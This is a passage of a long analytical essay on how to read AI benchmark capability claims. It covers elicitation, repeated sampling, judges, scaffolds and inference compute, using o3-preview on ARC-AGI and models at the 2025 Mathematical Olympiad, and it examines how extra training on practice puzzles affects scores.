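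METR's guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which a small general fix would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Submitting an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left, is a spurious failure, while reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept is a real one. METR recommends fixing the spurious failures and leaving the real ones in the score. It describes this scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

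### Capability as a conditional

The elicitation view is a conditional claim that these weights would solve the task if someone ran them under configuration C. The claim can be true even if nobody ever uses C, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A headline run tests the claim directly because the company did use C. A failure under some other configuration doesn't refute the claim.

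The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a careful account of this view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. They identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute. They treat prompts, sampling procedures and even the way software splits text into tokens as "background conditions", which vary from test to test. They cite a finding that a different way of splitting text significantly improved language models' results on ARC, though it would be strange to say that the change taught the models to solve more puzzles.

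Harding and Sharadin think most people in the field already use a simple definition, under which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. They reject this as incomplete, because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Their example is a man who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised the label on each one. He can recognise those vases, but he can't detect forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

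They therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. When the output fits that description, they say the model is "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. One test for trying is to change the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. On an ARC puzzle, the submitted grid should change when the example pairs follow a new rule, but not when the same pairs are reordered. If a model samples at random, its answers vary anyway, so the tester would have to compare how often each answer appears.

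Google's altered versions of the 2024 Olympiad problems work somewhat like this test. The gold-medal version of Deep Think scored 76.2% on them, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised published solutions.

### Having an ability and being placed to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes a general ability from a specific one, which also requires the means and the opportunity. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to commercial AI. Users of a web application can usually change only the prompt, because the company fixes everything else, so the model may have an ability that nobody can use through that product.

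This resolves part of the disagreement with those who credit the whole system. If the Deep Think that subscribers received had the same weights as the gold version, it would be true both that those weights could produce five correct Olympiad proofs and that the product could not. Subscribers would care mostly about what the product could do.

Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* distinguishes two senses in which an ability can be general. Someone may keep the ability without an opportunity to use it, or the ability may work in a wide range of circumstances. o3-preview scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private ARC tasks with 1,024 samples than with 6. Its ability to solve those extra tasks is general in the first sense, but it may appear only in a narrow range of expensive configurations. A reader who hears that a model "can" solve 87.5% of the puzzles will probably assume the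 second sense.

### How cheap success can become

Under a loose version of this view, a model counts as capable too easily. By the pass@k formula, a model that solves a problem in only 0.1% of its attempts still has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts.

| Chance per sample | At least one success in 6 | At least one success in 1,024 | Average number right in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
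| 0.01% | 0.06% | 9.7% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% | 1 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 99.997% | 10 |
| 10% | 47% | almost 100% | 102 |

On some tests, a 0.1% success rate takes no ability. A program that picks one of the AIME's 1,000 possible answers at random is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 guesses per question and an answer key to pick out any correct guess, it would be credited with solving 64% of the questions.

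Harding and Sharadin extend this argument with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores the question and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could write any text, so given enough time it would write any proof. If something else could recognise the proof, a search for UNIFORM's best conditions would succeed, even though the model contributes nothing.

Blind search has also done well in practice. In its December 2024 announcement, ARC Prize noted that basic brute-force enumeration had reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI years earlier, when language models were scoring close to zero. Such a search relies heavily on the check that recognises a good candidate.

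A model that rarely succeeds may still be doing far better than chance. A three-by-three grid with ten possible colours per cell can be filled in a billion ways. A model that finds the right one in 0.1% of attempts does so a million times as often as random filling would, so its weights must contain a good deal of relevant information. But the model has no way to give the right answer on request. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a person can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but can't reliably pick a red one. Similarly, being able to produce 1,024 answers that include the right one is different from being able to produce the right one.

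### Four restrictions

An advocate of the elicitation view can answer the objection by counting a configuration as suitable only if it meets limits on budget, outside information, selection among attempts, and luck.

A bounded budget rules out UNIFORM. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of writing one particular proof of 1,000 tokens is 1 in 10^5000. A proof can be worded in many ways, but far too few to make success feasible within any real budget. A bounded budget does not rule out the AIME guesser, because 1,024 guesses take almost no compute.

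The evaluator also has to set the bound independently of the run. Every headline run was feasible for the company that paid for it, so requiring feasibility alone would exclude none of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability relative to a computational budget and a minimum success rate, both of which someone has to choose. The choice matters a great deal for o3-preview, whose larger configuration cost $4,560 per puzzle at ARC Prize's current estimate. A well-funded attacker could afford that for a valuable task, but it is absurd next to the $5 that people were paid. No one outside the two companies can apply a limit in tokens or dollars to the Olympiad systems, because neither company disclosed its total compute.

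The configuration should also supply no information about the particular task. METR treats the lack of a generally useful hint as a spurious failure, because adding the same text to every prompt would fix it. Needing a hint about one particular task is a real failure. o3-preview does well by this standard, because the worked examples are part of each puzzle and ARC Prize published its prompt with the results, so outsiders can check it for clues. Google's general hints about Olympiad problems would also pass if they were as general as Google said. It is more doubtful that the gold Deep Think would pass if it could look up solutions in Google's corpus while answering, because a similar problem's solution might contain the key step. OpenAI did not disclose its Olympiad prompts, so outsiders can't check them.

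Feedback on whether a model's last answer was right is also task-specific information. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Later submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they were not. OpenAI's 2025 programming entry also received this kind of feedback.

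Another restriction is that the same weights must select the answer. Otherwise, an answer key can pick out rare successes and produce a high score. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model received no feedback. When they graded only the first or last submission of those runs, scores fell on most of their tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the lost score on some tests by choosing among the submissions.

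MathArena's 2025 Olympiad test shows the difference between selection by the model and selection by the grader. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions, then used the same weights to judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI then cited the best of four such attempts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3. Picking the best of four after grading relies on the grader's knowledge. The knockout can also eliminate a correct proof. If the judge prefers a correct proof to a wrong one 90% of the time, a single correct proof among 32 has a 59% chance of winning all five of its rounds. Among 1,024 drafts, it would have to win ten rounds, and its chance would be 35%.

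A majority vote involves no judge, but it satisfies the spirit of the restriction because a program that only counts answers adds no knowledge of the puzzle. It also answers the objection about rare successes, because a right answer that appears in 0.1% of samples would appear about once in 1,024, and two wrong answers that each appeared a few times would take both of the attempts ARC Prize allows. If OpenAI used a vote, as seems most likely, the right answer was usually among o3-preview's most common answers on the puzzles it solved. If OpenAI instead used a judge with different weights, the score reflects what the two models achieved together.

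The Olympiad systems each submitted one proof per problem, so their scores don't depend on graders choosing the best of many. But Brown declined to describe OpenAI's multi-agent method, which could have included a separately trained judge. Google said that Deep Think itself combined its ideas, which suggests but doesn't prove that the same weights both generated and combined them.

Finally, the success should be repeatable. Kenny's example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once and can't do it again. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs. A model that solves a task half the time passes this test 81% of the time, and one that solves it 10% of the time passes 8% of the time. The rule is fairly strict, but it can't replace the restriction on selection, because someone guessing AIME answers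 at random, with 1,024 guesses and an answer key in every run, would pass on 94% of questions.

The whole run, including the selection, has to be repeatable, rather than each sample. o3-preview's larger configuration solved most of 100 different puzzles, which one lucky guess can't explain. ARC Prize did not report how often the configuration would solve the same puzzle again. If OpenAI used a vote, a second set of 1,024 samples should almost always produce the same winner wherever the right answer led by a clear margin.

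There is less evidence for the Olympiad. OpenAI and Google each reported one set of five correct proofs. Google also tested its gold-medal version on 30 other advanced problems, where it scored 65.7%, so its success was not limited to one contest. OpenAI published no comparable results for its experimental model.

### Whose weights a result concerns

Even a result that meets all four restrictions is evidence about only one set of weights. The released o3 is a different model from o3-preview, so o3-preview's scores aren't direct evidence about the released o3, and the released o3's lower scores don't show that o3-preview's were inflated. Because the two share a name, anyone making a claim about what "o3" can do needs to specify which model they mean.

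Related models can provide indirect evidence. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, since tuning changes the weights. But they argue that if a small amount of tuning produces a skill, the original model probably already had it. The gold-medal Deep Think's result would be good evidence about the subscriber version if Google had made one from the other with light tuning. It would be much weaker evidence if the subscriber version were a smaller model trained to imitate the gold-medal one. Google's word "variation" could describe either case.

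In its remark about latent potential, Epoch AI extrapolates even further, from o3-mini to Deep Think. These models come from different companies, so the remark is best read as a judgement about what that generation of models was close to doing. Direct evidence about a public model has to come from running that model. Epoch AI mentions one such claim, by a UCLA professor who reported gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold and no extra training.

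A scaffold can also make it unclear which model the result is about. Harding and Sharadin allow that a scaffold that chains model calls in complex ways may create a new model. Repeated sampling followed by a vote seems simple enough to count as a background condition, but thousands of agents exchanging messages, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, may be too complex to count as one.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models by testing each one under the conditions that suit it best, because a prompt that helps one may hinder another. McFadyen and colleagues want comparisons over time to use the same protocol and the same broad range of compute. An evaluator could largely reconcile these recommendations by giving each model the same compute budget and letting it use that budget in the way that works best for it. Nobody has published such a comparison between o3-preview and the released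 o3.

### What would count against the view

The elicitation view is hard to refute because its advocates can always blame a failure on the configuration. McFadyen and colleagues say that when extra compute brings little improvement in their tests, other scaffolds might still bring more. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 34 of the 400 public ARC tasks, and ARC Prize described the failed tasks as straightforward for people. An advocate could say that a better prompt would have solved those too. Without a limit on such replies, no test could show that a model lacks an ability.

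METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. The evaluators don't have to rule out that one of a hundred different strategies might work. If second teams regularly found large gains with little effort, the evaluators' scores would be poor guides to what the weights can reach. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, which shows that such gains are possible.

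The claim that a particular score is due to the weights is easier to test. An evaluator could replace the model with a much weaker one and keep the rest of the configuration. If the score hardly changed, it would be mostly due to the selection rule or the scaffold. Repeating the run could show that the original success was luck, and altering the problems could reveal memorisation.

For o3-preview, the most useful evidence OpenAI could publish is how often the right answer appeared among the 1,024 samples for each puzzle. The 87.5% would be strong evidence about the weights if the right answer typically appeared in hundreds of those samples. If it appeared once or twice and a separately trained judge picked it out, much of the score would be due to the judge.

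## What more inference compute adds when the weights stay the same

Little published evidence shows how much each part of the o3 and Olympiad configurations contributed to the results, but other researchers have run controlled experiments on models that anyone can use. They keep the weights fixed, change the configuration and measure how the score changes.

Their results bear on the first real disagreement among the three views. A headline score is evidence about the weights if a bigger configuration brings out an ability they already had, but it should be credited to the larger system if the configuration supplies something they lack. Either way, customers benefit only if they can buy or build the configuration.

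### Thirty-two drafts and a knockout

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested six public models on the 2025 Olympiad. For each problem, a model wrote 32 drafts and chose one through the knockout described in the previous section. Two people independently graded the winning proof out of 7 points, giving partial credit. The researchers repeated the whole procedure four times with each model and averaged the results.

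| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Problem 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Problem 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
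| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per run | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

Bronze took 19 points, or 45%. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and the released o3 16.7%.

The researchers did not grade a run with only one draft per problem, so the benefit of having 32 is uncertain. One judge looked briefly at some of the raw drafts, found many very weak, and estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without the selection. If that is about right, the knockout roughly quadrupled GPT-5's score. The judge also noticed that some rejected drafts were more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models seem to have selected drafts for more than polish.

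Selection can't help if no draft contains a proof. On problem 2, each of the six models wrote 128 drafts over the four runs, and only Grok 4 earned any points. A model that solved the problem in 5% of its drafts would have written about six correct proofs, and at least one would probably have won its knockout. The models' chances of solving problem 2 in a single draft must therefore have been very low.

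### Drafting, checking and correcting

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much further with three of the same models. Their scaffold solved five of the six problems, including problem 2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Grok 4 and with GPT-5. In each case a single model did all the work, without web search, code or other tools. The procedure has six steps:

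1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of the final answer and tells the model to present only partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a different prompt, the same model checks the solution line by line and writes a bug report. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the claim may be true but the proof is incomplete. It must not fix anything at this stage.
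4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Repeating the check matters because most candidate proofs of a hard problem are wrong. If one check passes a correct proof 90% of the time and a flawed proof 50% of the time, 59% of correct proofs and 3% of flawed ones would pass all five of a series of independent checks. If one candidate in 20 is correct, about half of the accepted proofs would be correct, compared with 9% after a single check. Real checks will do somewhat worse, because all five use the same model and may miss the same error each time. Huang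 and Yang did not measure their checker's error rates, but they say that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that a mathematician would consider trivial.

### Why the thinking limit mattered

Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, well below the roughly 56,000 tokens that o3-preview averaged per attempt at a grid puzzle. At o3-preview's estimated speed, a model would reach Gemini's limit in about eight minutes. Huang and Yang found that Gemini could use a few thousand tokens to prove a trivial fact, and that it almost always used all its thinking tokens on the first draft.

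The second step gave the model another 32,768 tokens to continue from what it had written, and each correction gave it more. The scaffold let the model work on one solution across a series of short calls, so most of the compute it added was serial. Users have less control over how long Grok 4 and GPT-5 think, but Huang and Yang believe that similar limits apply to those models.

This could explain why 32 drafts were a poor substitute. If a proof takes 100,000 tokens of thinking to find, 32 attempts that each stop at 32,768 tokens will all end too early, and choosing among them can only yield the best unfinished attempt.

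Even with the extra length, all three models failed on problem 6. Gemini found an easy upper bound of 4,048, then used a false claim about how the tiles could lie to try to prove that no smaller number would work, although the true answer is smaller. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose first proofs often had errors and gaps even where the final answer was right. Rounds of self-checking and revision improved the proofs, but problem 6 remained hard.

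### How far the comparison can be trusted

Huang and Yang compare their result with MathArena's scores. Their figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match MathArena's own paper, but they list Grok 4 at 21.4%, where the paper gives 11.9%. They also report their scaffold's accuracy as about 85.7%, although five problems out of six is 83.3%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion, but the two experiments differed in more than how long the models ran.

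Balunovic and colleagues used each supplier's recommended settings without further tuning, while Huang and Yang wrote detailed instructions for Olympiad proofs. The difference in prompts probably mattered most for Grok 4, which often gave MathArena little more than a final answer. A prompt requiring a full proof would fix much of that without extra compute, so these bare answers are a good example of what METR calls a spurious failure.

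Huang and Yang had used their checking prompt since well before the Olympiad, which limits how far they could have fitted it to these problems. But in their first experiments they gave Gemini hints to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else in their code and solved both problems again with more compute. They conclude that the hints saved computation rather than adding an ability. That is plausible, and it also means that a few words of advice can replace a good deal of compute, so a run with hints understates how much is needed without them.

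The grading was also less independent than MathArena's, in which judges graded anonymised solutions. Huang and Yang printed every proof in full, so anyone can check them, but they report no outside grading of the Olympiad solutions.

It is also unclear which experiment used more compute, because Huang and Yang ran their scaffold "some number of times" to get a correct solution and do not say how many. One run without corrections takes seven model calls, for a draft, a revision and five checks. Each round of correction adds at most three more. A MathArena attempt takes 63 calls, for 32 drafts and 31 comparisons, so a single run of the scaffold would need about 19 rounds of correction to match it. Huang and Yang's total could have been smaller than MathArena's or many times larger.

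The GPT-5 result has a separate problem because OpenAI released the model after the contest, when the problems and solutions were already public. Huang and Yang reply that any leak would have helped GPT-5 in both experiments, so the gain from 38.1% must come from the scaffold. This is only partly convincing, since a model that has partly memorized a solution may need the scaffold's multiple rounds to reconstruct it. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are better evidence because both models came out before the Olympiad.

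Results from a second contest remove several of these doubts. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition (IMC), a proof contest for university students. Huang and Yang report that the scaffold scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among the 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. The contest took place after the code's release, so nobody could have fitted the prompts to its problems, and MathArena did the testing rather than the scaffold's makers. But the two runs used different amounts of compute and different prompts, so nobody can yet tell how much of the 37-point gain came from longer work and how much from better instructions.

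All of these models were general-purpose. A model trained specifically to write proofs, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), can do better with a single attempt, but its weights differ, so comparing it with the general-purpose models doesn't isolate the effect of more inference compute.

### The same samples under different selection rules

The Olympiad experiments changed several things at once. Questions with short answers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can apply different selection rules to the same set of samples. *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a range of models, each of which answered a question several times, then read shortened versions of its own attempts and wrote a new answer. The prompt instructed the model to assess the attempts critically instead of following the majority, and to solve the question from scratch if they all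 seemed wrong.

These are the scores for eight samples per question on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition-style mathematics questions:

| Model | Average single sample | Majority vote | Merged answer | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |
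| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.3% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 57.0% |

With eight samples per problem, GPT-5 scored 67.0% by voting, 79.5% by merging the samples, and 86.0% on pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. Voting did slightly worse than the average single sample, at 69.9%, but reached 73.0% with 16 samples, so a difference of a few points here may be chance. Merging gained 9.6 of the 16.1 points between the average sample and pass@8. Gaining the other 6.5 would have required the answer key to identify the correct samples.

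Merging did not always beat voting, and with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, it did slightly worse. The merged score also reflects some serial compute, because the model reasons again after reading its attempts.

Another result from Wang and colleagues shows that pass@k can be misleading on its own. On GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 48.8% with single samples and 51.5% with merged answers, but its pass@8 was 85.9%. Each GPQA question has four options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time.

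The same number of tokens can also produce different scores. In *Parallel-Probe* (2026), Zheng, Huang and colleagues drew 128 chains of thought per problem from small Qwen3 models and forced each chain to give an answer every 500 tokens. They could then calculate the result of a majority vote for any number of chains of any length. For the same total number of tokens, accuracy varied substantially with how they divided the tokens between more chains and longer ones, and increasing the number or length of chains did not always help.

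Much of the parallel compute also came too late to change the result. On average, the answer that won the vote first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest chain. Zheng and colleagues stopped generation once the leading answer was stable and dropped chains that kept giving other answers. With the smallest model, this used 22% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Some of the 5.7 billion tokens in o3-preview's larger run may have been redundant in the same way, although o3-preview is a far stronger model and the test was different.

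### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 study, in which McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same scaffold. Their main experiment covered three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task on five tests:

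- FrontierMath, with 12 public problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert-level questions and no multiple choice
- HealthBench, with 100 medical conversations
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software engineering tasks
- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer

An attempt could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the test. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if it kept submitting the same one. In five of the ten attempts, the only feedback was that the scaffold had saved the answer. In the other five, the feedback showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

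The study measured longer work by comparing the budget that evaluators typically use with the much larger one. It measured parallel attempts by dividing the larger budget among ten shorter attempts instead of spending it all on one. The gains, averaged over the six models, are in percentage points except for the two HealthBench budget gains, which use that test's own scale:

| Test | Increase in budget per attempt | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain from splitting the larger budget ten ways |
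|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 28.3 |

Longer attempts helped most on FrontierMath, though the average rests on only 12 problems and varied widely among models. Gains on the two software tests were small, but length may still matter there, because their usual budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the budget rose 625-fold. In the institute's results from 71 cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens.

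Even the gains without feedback came partly from the scoring rather than from longer thought, because the study gave credit for any correct submission. A user without the answer key would have had to decide which submission to believe.

### Ten attempts and a perfect judge

The last column of the table depends even more on the answer key. It compares pass@10 with pass@1 at equal total compute, which assumes a perfect judge that can always pick out a correct answer if any of the ten attempts has one. Good tests can come close to such a judge for software tasks, but nothing comparable exists for medical questions.

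On FrontierMath, one attempt with 10 million tokens solved 62.5% of the problems. An attempt with 1 million would solve about 51%, estimated by subtracting the larger budget's average gain of 11.7 points across both feedback conditions. Ten attempts with 1 million tokens each solved 65.3% if a perfect judge chose among them. Using ten times as many tokens therefore added about 12 points through longer work or 14 through more attempts, though the gain from more attempts would shrink with a realistic judge. With 12 problems, the difference of 2.8 points is about a third of one problem, so the two methods were practically equal even when a perfect judge favoured the parallel attempts.

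Separate attempts had a clearer advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 60.6% against 41.7%. To check the grading, the institute regraded a sample with two stronger models and found that its automatic grader had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions.

The HealthBench gain is much less certain. The automatic grader's scores were noisy, and random errors push pass@10 up because one lucky grade in ten is enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions, but that is true of an average, not of pass@10. The institute measured a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. With errors of that size, a response that deserved 0.30 would pass about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such responses would pass 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors tended to cluster on particular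 questions, which weakens the effect, but some of the 28.3 points are probably noise.

Newer models tended to gain less from parallel attempts on all five tests. Based on the study's rank correlations, the newer model had the smaller gain in 13 of the 15 possible pairs among six models on TerminalBench, and in 10 of 15 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even with the perfect judge, because they could make good use of a long attempt and splitting the budget prevented it.

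If this trend holds, the configuration that suited o3-preview in 2024 would be a poor use of compute on a 2026 model. It would also be wrong to assume that more samples would add another ten or twelve points to the score of a newer model tested with one long attempt.

### Which gains belong to the weights

The strongest evidence for the elicitation view comes from letting a model think for longer. When a model continues its own work, the run contains only general instructions and text that the same weights produced. Huang and Yang's scaffold gave the models no proofs and no answer key, so the ideas in their hint-free proofs came from the weights. This evidence also gives some support to the view that headline scores describe what people can use. Anyone with API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro could have run the public code in 2025, months before Google's subscribers got a gold-level version of Deep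 Think. But they would have needed to know about the scaffold and pay for an unstated number of runs, and the ordinary product stopped after 32,768 tokens.

The gain from more attempts can be credited to the weights only to the extent that the model can recognise or reconstruct the right answer. GPT-5 achieved about 60% of the possible gain on BeyondAIME this way, and GPT-OSS-20B about 15%. Gains from voting can also be credited to the weights, since a vote adds no knowledge of the problem. Any further gain measured by pass@k requires a judge outside the model. Two configurations with the same weights and samples can differ by almost 20 points, which favours the view that the score belongs to a larger system.

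Feedback on answers adds information that the weights did not have. On Humanity's Last Exam it almost doubled the gain from a larger budget, while on FrontierMath it made no significant difference to how often the models eventually succeeded. A score that depends on feedback measures both the model and whatever checks its answers. That can be realistic for a programmer with a good test suite, but not for someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer.

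The same inference configuration produces very different scores with different weights. Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 samples from each of two models. Averaged over three mathematics contests, the model with 0.6 billion weights scored 22.8% and the one with 1.7 billion scored 47.0%, using a similar number of tokens. In the merging experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 41.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0% with the same procedure. Neither procedure made the weaker model perform like the stronger one, which is evidence against the idea that the configuration supplies the ability.

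Those who credit the whole system can instead point out that Huang and Yang's scaffold raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Olympiad score by about 50 points, while the best and worst of MathArena's six models were only 31 points apart. The configuration can therefore matter more to a score than the choice among leading models. Both findings are compatible with the restricted elicitation view, which holds that the weights limit what any affordable configuration can achieve and that most configurations fall short of that limit. Given these findings, quoting a score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" without saying how it was run is misleading.

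### An experiment that would settle the o3 case

o3-preview gained 11.8 points from extra samples alone, so its case looks like one of parallel compute with a vote or a judge. To find out what those points mean, someone would have to draw 1,024 samples per semi-private puzzle from o3-preview and from the released o3, with the same prompt and the same token limit for each sample, and keep every answer. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, one stored set would be enough to calculate the score for 1, 6, 32 or 1,024 samples, under a majority vote and with a perfect judge. Forcing answers partway through each chain would show the effect of length as well.

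Several outcomes would be informative:

- If a vote over o3-preview's samples gave about 87.5%, the result would need no judge and would be good evidence about the weights. If the vote fell well short, OpenAI's selection rule must have done more than count answers.
- If the vote reached its final level after a few dozen samples, the headline cost of the larger run would greatly overstate what the score required.
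- If the released o3 rose from its 60.8% to somewhere near o3-preview's scores, customers had a comparable model and lacked only the configuration. If it stayed near 60%, the difference lay mainly in the weights, and o3-preview's scores said little about the product.

OpenAI may already have half of the data, if it kept the samples from December 2024. Scoring them again would cost almost nothing, whereas a new run would cost about $456,000 at ARC Prize's current estimate. The other half would come from the released o3. At the $0.50 per task that ARC Prize recorded for that model at high effort, 64 samples for each of the 100 puzzles would cost about $3,200, and 1,024 would cost about $51,000. ARC Prize could collect these samples without OpenAI's help while the model remains on sale.

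## What extra training contributed to the headline results

Drawing the same number of samples from o3-preview and the released o3 would show how much their different weights affect performance, but not why the weights differ. One known difference in their training is that OpenAI trained o3-preview on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1's public training set. Google likewise gave the gold-medal Deep Think extra training in writing proofs. If this training accounts for much of the scores, they reflect models prepared for a particular kind of test, and neither the ordinary model nor extra compute explains them.

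### o3-preview's 300 practice puzzles

The rules allowed OpenAI to train on the 300 or so public training tasks it used, and ARC Prize scored none of them. Chollet and colleagues write that the public training tasks exist to show the format and teach the basic concepts the test assumes, such as objects, simple geometry and arithmetic with small numbers.

The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argues that a model trained on ARC-AGI puzzles no longer shows how well it would solve them without that training. "Cheated" is too strong, because the rules permit such training, but it does make it unfair to compare o3-preview with models that had none.

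ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned", which suggests a copy of o3 adjusted for this test. But an OpenAI employee said at the time that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that the company used the same general model for all its o3 tests, and that it did no further tuning for particular subjects. OpenAI has not said whether o3 read the solved puzzles or practised on them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct grid. That practice would probably have taught it more about how to approach a puzzle.

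A model could learn from three hundred puzzles to read grids written as rows of numbers, check a proposed rule against every worked example before using it, and recognise common transformations, such as rotating a shape or changing colours by a fixed scheme. It could not learn the answers to the scored tasks from them, because each task has its own rule.

Familiarity with the puzzles alone does not seem to be enough for a high score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the test's third edition, reports that the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they answered without a reasoning stage. Those models had probably seen many ARC puzzles, which had been on the public web for years.

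Systems built for ARC can score surprisingly well with little general ability. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights and no general pretraining, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, between the released o3's scores at low and medium effort. Learning specific to these puzzles can therefore raise scores a great deal, although the 300 ARC tasks in o3's huge training mixture may have had a much smaller effect than a design devoted to ARC.

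Testing an o3 that had never trained on the ARC puzzles would show directly how much that training contributed to its score. In December 2024 ARC Prize said that it had not yet tested "the ARC-untrained model", and the announcement still included that statement after the foundation's last price correction a year later. The April 2025 retest can't replace this test, because the released o3 also differed from o3-preview in other ways.

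### Signs of overfitting in later models

ARC-AGI was designed to defeat memorisation by making every task different and keeping the scored tasks private. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a reasoning model could get round this. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. With millions of puzzles, the training data would cover the possible rules so densely that a new task would resemble something the model had already practised, leaving it much less to work out during the test.

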